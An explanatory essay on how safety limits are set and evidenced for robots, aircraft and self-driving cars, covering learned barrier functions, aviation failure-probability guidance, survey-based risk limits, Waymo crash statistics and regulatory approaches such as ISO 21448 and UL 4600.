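When a robot's movements are too complicated for engineers to write a barrier function by hand, they can train a neural network to act as one. If the network's input describes only nearby robots and obstacles, each robot can run a copy, and the network works for a group of any size.

In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021), Qin, Zhang and colleagues trained such a network with eight simulated robots and used it with up to 1,024. In *GCBF+* (2024), Zhang, So and colleagues proved that a single barrier function of this kind can keep a group of any size safe. In simulations with complicated movements, their method did up to 20% better than the best hand-written barrier function in groups of up to 256 robots, and up to 40% better than leading reinforcement learning methods in groups of 1,024. They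 also tried it on a small swarm of real drones.

The proof in *GCBF+* applies to a function that satisfies the barrier condition in every possible state. Training only pushes the network towards satisfying it in the states that occur during training. Until a verification tool checks the remaining states, the results with 1,024 robots are measurements that don't follow from the proof. Dense crowds are a particular concern, because in training with eight robots, no robot ever has more than seven others around it.

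Even when each robot has a high success rate in such experiments, almost every run can include a collision. If 99% of 1,024 robots reach their goals without a collision, about ten do not. If their failures were independent, the chance that all 1,024 succeeded in the same run would be 0.99^1024, or about 3 in 100,000. A warehouse operator therefore needs the rate per run or per hour. Counting each robot as a separate test also exaggerates the evidence, because a collision involves at least two robots and may cause further collisions.

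### From one site to another

A bound proved at one site applies elsewhere only if engineers can relate the scenarios at the two sites. The inequality that relates simulation to reality also applies here. If the robot behaves the same way in any given scenario at both sites, and every scenario that ends in failure is at most R times as likely at the new site as at the old one, then the risk at the new site is at most R times as high.

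If it rains in 1% of scenarios at the old site and 30% at the new one, and the sites are otherwise alike, R is 30. A limit of 10⁻⁶ at the old site then becomes 3 × 10⁻⁵ at the new one. If the new site has ice and the old one never does, no finite R exists, and the old site's limit gives none for the new site.

Engineers can close the gap with targeted tests. In the rain example, they would need about 900,000 failure-free tests in the rain, instead of 3 million drawn from all the new site's scenarios, to show that rain contributes at most 10⁻⁶ to the risk there. They would still have to add the risk in dry weather.

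A formal proof transfers to a new site more easily than a measured failure rate. The robot is still safe throughout the verified region Ω if the proof's assumptions, such as the maximum speed of pedestrians and the grip of the floor, hold there. But the share of scenarios outside Ω may differ. If it rises from 1% to 5% and the robot fails in the same fraction of them, the limit on the residual risk rises fivefold. Engineers can measure that share from a few thousand scenarios recorded at the site before the robot operates there.

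Crash rates can differ between cities even when a fleet's combined rate is low. In the IIHS study, for example, Waymo's low overall crash rate did not hold in Austin. Some cities also have much shorter records than others. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 92 million miles in Phoenix but only 8.6 million in Atlanta. At the average human rate in Waymo's comparison, drivers in Atlanta would have had about two crashes with serious injury or worse over that distance. Even if Waymo had no such crashes there, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 16% chance of the same result. The 95% reduction for all five cities together is strong evidence, but the Atlanta record is too short to show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers there.

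The number of robots also counts as part of the site. A bound for a warehouse with ten robots does not cover the same warehouse with 100, because the robots meet more often and in larger groups. Engineers can extend the bound only with a proof that holds for any number of robots, such as one based on a contract, or with new tests in the warehouse with 100 robots.

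## Which limits are set for aircraft, cars and other robots, and what has been shown

He and colleagues give three examples of limits for large-scale use. Each comes from a different source and counts something different.

| Machine | Limit | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | One kind of catastrophic failure |
| Self-driving cars | 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" | Deaths per person per year |
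| Robots that handle objects | 10⁻⁴ per item | Failures, which He and colleagues do not define |

The limits for aircraft and robot arms can't be compared without knowing how much each machine does and how much harm a failure causes. The number for aircraft is 100,000 times smaller than the one for robot arms, which He and colleagues credit to a 2025 article by Howe and Liu in *Science Robotics*. An arm that handles 600 items an hour and fails at the permitted rate has a failure about every 17 hours. If nearly all of these failures are dropped parcels, and only one in a million injures somebody, the arm causes an injury about once every 17 million hours.

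### The aircraft limit

Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on large aircraft, engineers list the aircraft's failure conditions, which are harmful effects such as a complete loss of steering, whatever faults cause them. The worse the effect, the lower its permitted probability.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit for each failure condition, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
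| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The limit of 10⁻⁹ therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. The older European guidance *AMJ 25.1309* derives it from a target of at most one serious accident caused by system failures in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The guidance "arbitrarily" assumes that about 100 failure conditions could cause such an accident, and divides 10⁻⁷ by 100.

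A fleet of a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years completes 90 million hours. At the limit, the expected number of accidents over that time is 0.09 from any one failure condition and nine from all 100 together.

Smaller aircraft have looser limits. In the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), the limit for light single-engine aircraft is calculated from a rate of about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility. System failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, and the FAA assumed ten possible catastrophic failure conditions, so the limit for each condition is 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. The limit tightens to 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ for larger or more complex aircraft, and reaches 10⁻⁹ only for small commuter airliners.

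He and colleagues attribute their figure to the 2012 edition of CS-23, the European specification for small aeroplanes. Later editions, such as EASA's *CS-23 Amendment 6 and AMC & GM to CS-23 Issue 4*, have replaced that edition, but the figure is still in use, including for some new kinds of aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European rules for aircraft that take off vertically apply 10⁻⁹ to catastrophic failures in the stricter of two categories.

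### The self-driving car limit

He and colleagues write that self-driving cars are ready for large-scale use if their crash rate is provably below 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population". The number comes from a survey of 499 people in China, reported in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), and is a rate of deaths, not crashes.

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent explain the method and repeat the survey in South Korea. Participants rated how acceptable they found a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. Half of them rated the risks of human drivers and half those of self-driving cars. The researchers then fitted a curve to find the risk that half of each group would accept.

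| Road deaths per million people per year | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by half, from self-driving cars | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Accepted by half, from human drivers | 2.1 | 10 |
| Actual | 188 | 85 |

The absolute answers are hard to take literally, because half of the Chinese participants would not accept even a ninetieth of the risk that people in China already live with. The ratio between the two kinds of car is steadier, with participants in both countries wanting self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, one of the researchers behind the first survey called its results "not conclusive". The Korean results make the ratio more convincing, but they also show that the absolute limit can differ fourfold between countries.

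How strict a limit per person is also depends on how much self-driving cars are used. The United States has about 340 million people, so a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would permit 170 deaths a year. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, with 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022. If self-driving cars drove all those miles, 170 deaths would make them about 250 times as safe as human drivers. If they drove only the 200 million miles a year that Waymo's cars now cover, 170 deaths would make them more than 60 times as deadly as human drivers. The researchers had told participants to imagine that self-driving cars provided all daily transport, so the limit makes sense only in that case.

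If the limit means crashes per mile, as the term "crash rate" suggests, it allows one crash per two million miles. That is only about four times better than American drivers, who have 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles.

### Ways of choosing a limit

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that a vehicle can cause without any part breaking, for example when its software misreads a scene. Manufacturers have to justify the limit they choose. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* lists four accepted ways of doing so:

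- The new system is at least as safe as comparable existing ones.
- It prevents more harm than it causes.
- It adds little to the death rate of the age group that is least likely to die.
- Its makers have reduced the risk as far as they reasonably can.

One example in the standard is automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision if the car brakes for no reason. To set the limit, engineers divide the distance that all cars drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If the result is a million miles, the system may brake without cause at most once in a million miles. This limit is cautious because most unnecessary braking does not cause a collision. Engineers can make it stricter by adding a safety factor.

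The choice of method greatly affects the evidence a company needs. The table applies four possible limits to deaths on American roads. The second limit comes from a 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, which suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a guide. The table converts this to a rate per mile by assuming a speed of 25 miles per hour.

| Limit | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles without a death for 95% confidence | Time at 200 million miles a year |
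|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as human drivers | 1.34 | 224 million | 1.1 years |
| EU guide figure | 0.4 | 750 million | 3.8 years |
| 4.5 times as safe as human drivers | 0.3 | 1 billion | 5 years |
| Half of Chinese participants accept it, all traffic self-driving | 0.005 | 56 billion | 280 years |

A strict limit can also cause more deaths by keeping safer cars off the road. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in 2017 for allowing cars that are only slightly safer than the average driver, because the cars would improve with use and save more people in the long run. Liu and colleagues find this sensible in principle but warn that such cars would still have many crashes, which might lead the public to reject them. A better safety record alone may not win acceptance, since students in one of their experiments were less willing to accept the risk of a self-driving taxi than that of a human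 driver with the same record, mainly because they trusted the taxi less.

Separate limits for each severity prevent a company from offsetting more deaths with fewer minor crashes. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, use limits on the rates of accidents, injuries and deaths to decide how a car should drive. They simulated a car that has to brake for a jaywalking pedestrian while another vehicle follows close behind. Braking hard makes the car less likely to hit the pedestrian but more likely to be hit from behind. A single limit on the number of crashes would count both collisions equally, although hitting the pedestrian is usually far worse.

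Under the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, a company whose robot already meets a fixed limit must still make any further improvement that is cheap and effective. But people have to judge what is reasonable, so two regulators may disagree about the same robot.

### When a good average hides a risk

The average risk can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose that, over a certain distance, human drivers kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians, while self-driving cars would kill 20 people in cars and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by half, even though pedestrians would face 50% more risk. The pedestrians did not choose to ride in the cars and may gain nothing from them.

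Someone who counts only lives can reply that rejecting the cars would let 50 people die to protect ten pedestrians. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't settle whether a company may impose a higher risk on people who have not agreed to it. Another answer is to set a separate limit for each group, which requires more evidence. If pedestrians account for a fifth of deaths, showing that the cars are no worse for them takes five times as many miles of driving, or 1.1 billion instead of 224 million.

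Aviation already has rules against hiding risk in an average. If a failure matters only during landing, the FAA does not let engineers spread its probability over a ten-hour flight. The FAA also has a rule for faults that can stay hidden for many flights. Suppose a backup is broken, without anyone knowing, for a thousandth of the time, and the main system fails once in a million hours. The average risk of losing both is 10⁻⁹ per hour, but passengers on an aircraft with the broken backup face a risk of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The FAA therefore also caps the risk on those flights, at about 10⁻⁵ per hour, and limits how often the hidden fault may be present. A regulator could similarly set a strict limit on the average risk from robots and a looser limit that holds for every group and every common situation.

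Waymo's record so far does not suggest that its cars have shifted risk onto pedestrians. In announcing a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles, the company reported a 92% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians, larger than the reduction in injury crashes overall.

### Aircraft software: a process in place of a proof

Engineers can calculate failure probabilities for physical parts from the records of similar parts. Software fails because of design mistakes, not wear. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators do not require statistical proof that such mistakes are rare enough. Instead, a manufacturer has to show that it followed good practice, which for software means the guidelines DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe.

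The FAA accepts a process called development assurance for systems with too many states to test exhaustively. Developers write down all the requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify that the software meets them. The work must be more rigorous where a failure would do more harm. None of these steps measures whether the software meets the 10⁻⁹ limit.

Even hardware must do more than meet the numerical limit. The FAA treats its figures as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement, and it allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable. Failures count as one unless engineers can show that they are independent. A robot whose three cameras feed the same neural network would have difficulty meeting such a rule, because one error in the network could make all three cameras useless.

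Bishop and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators want a safety argument for software in a nuclear plant to include independent checks, such as statistical tests, as well as evidence of good development. Statistical tests are feasible because each protection system in a plant is only one of several layers, so its own limit is much less strict than 10⁻⁹.

Airliners are very safe, and the aviation industry has learned from decades of compulsory incident reports. That record is evidence that the whole system of design rules, maintenance, pilots and investigation works, but it does not show that a good process would make a learned model equally safe. Developers cannot write down every requirement for recognising a pedestrian, and Bishop and colleagues note that machine learning undermines the established ways of checking software against its requirements.

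### Driverless cars: what the crash records can settle

Researchers have compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers several times. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes the early crash studies, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results for insurance claims. The last two rows contain Waymo's own figures from 2026.

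| What the researchers counted | Driverless miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 7.1 million | 55% |
| Crashes with any injury | 7.1 million | 80% |
| Insurance claims for property damage | 25.3 million | 88% |
| Insurance claims for injury | 25.3 million | 92% |
| Crashes with any injury | 271 million | 82% |
| Crashes with serious injury or worse | 271 million | 95% |

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed while the distance driven has grown almost fortyfold. The insurance results are a useful check because they come from a different kind of record. In those results, the reductions were still 86% and 90% against recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, so Waymo's advantage is not mainly because its cars are newer.

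Waymo's cars had only about three serious crashes, so the 95% confidence interval for the 95% reduction in such crashes runs from about 85% to 99%. The interval for crashes with any injury is much narrower because there were more of them. If the 841 injuries that Waymo says it prevented are 841 crashes, its cars had about 185 injury crashes, and the interval runs from about 79% to 84%. Both intervals treat the human crash rate as exactly known, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

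The cars have therefore roughly met the survey participants' demand for cars four to five times as safe, at least for injuries and on the streets where they have driven. The record is still too short to tell whether they have met it for deaths. At the national average rate, human drivers would have had about 3.6 deaths in 271 million miles. If a fleet had two deaths over that distance, its true rate could be from one fifteenth of the human rate to twice that rate. The national average also includes country roads and freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven little.

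Other companies' cars are harder to judge because researchers need both the number of crashes and the number of miles driven. American regulators require companies to report crashes, but *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that only some operators publish their mileage. The paper therefore compares the types of crash instead of their frequency, so it cannot show which cars are safer.

Figures from incident databases can mislead in either direction. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates 5.4 incidents per million miles for automated vehicles in the United States in 2025, down from 9.4 the year before. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates 1.67. Compared with the human rate of 2.1 police-reported crashes, the first figure makes the vehicles look dangerous and the second makes them look slightly safer than people, but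 neither comparison is sound. The second paper counts near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police, and divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone.

### Robot arms, surgical robots and humanoids

The numerical limits for industrial robots apply to their protective functions, such as stopping an arm when somebody opens the gate of its cage. The main standard, ISO 10218, revised in 2025, uses performance levels for these functions. At level d, a common requirement, a function must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The camera system by Thumm and colleagues falls just inside that level, with a bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

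Such a limit is not a limit on injuries. The arm can throw a badly gripped part across the room while the gate switch is working, and a failed switch injures nobody if a technician repairs it before anyone opens the gate.

Surgeons directly control nearly all surgical robots. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues examined reports about these robots made to US regulators from 2000 to 2013 and found 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, or about 83 deaths or injuries per 100,000 operations. This rate is a poor estimate of how often the robots themselves cause harm, because the reports often don't establish whether the robot, the surgeon or the illness was responsible, and hospitals may not report every event.

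For robots that run on learned models, most published figures measure whether the robot completes its task. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) describes systematic real-world tests as scarce and compares four models on four tasks, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* describes a much larger comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. A model trained on many tasks and then adapted did as well as or better than specialised models on nearly all tasks.

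Even 1,800 real trials without a failure would support only a limit of about one in 600, and showing the limit of 10⁻⁴ per item would take 30,000 such trials. Epoch AI concludes that robots are not yet reliable enough at the harder household and industrial tasks for widespread commercial use. A robot that often drops plates is a poor product but may still be safe, so a low task success rate does not show how likely a robot is to injure someone either.

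Cutting the power makes a robot arm safe in most cases, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, perhaps onto someone. Older standards did not have to solve this problem. In 2025, ISO was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

### Numbers, safety cases and gradual expansion

Rules for robots differ in whether they demand a number, a comparison or a reasoned argument.

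| Rule | What a manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|
| FAA guidance for large aircraft | A probability for each serious failure condition, and a controlled process for software |
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | A performance level for each protective function |
| ISO 21448, road vehicles | A limit that the manufacturer chooses and justifies, and evidence that the vehicle meets it |
| EU regulation of 2022, fully automated vehicles | Limits that the manufacturer sets, with 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as a guide |
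| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, with no fixed number |
| UL 4600, autonomous vehicles | A safety case that the company updates with experience from operation |

None of the rules for cars in the table requires a statistical proof of a fixed death rate before the first car goes into service. Where the standards discuss the amount of testing, they rely partly on judgement. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, covers cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. It suggests that about as much road testing "seems appropriate" for them as for cars that a person supervises all the time. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* points out that the usual calculation would require driving an infeasible distance. It reviews ways to reduce road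 testing and finds none that could fully replace it.

A safety case can include evidence that cannot be expressed as a single number, such as how a company investigates near misses, but a persuasive argument may contain an error that nobody notices. A numerical limit is easier to check, but a company can meet it by using a convenient definition of failure or a simulator that leaves out the hardest situations. ISO 21448 partly combines the two approaches. It requires manufacturers to look for unknown hazards as well as test known ones, and to check after release whether their estimate of the residual risk was accurate.

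Some regulators also let companies expand in steps. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public. The state can also reverse a step, as it did in October 2023 when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, but still let the company test with safety drivers. These permits limit how a company may operate. To limit accumulated risk as well, a regulator would have to tie fleet size to the evidence, for example through the confidence horizon that Bishop and colleagues propose.
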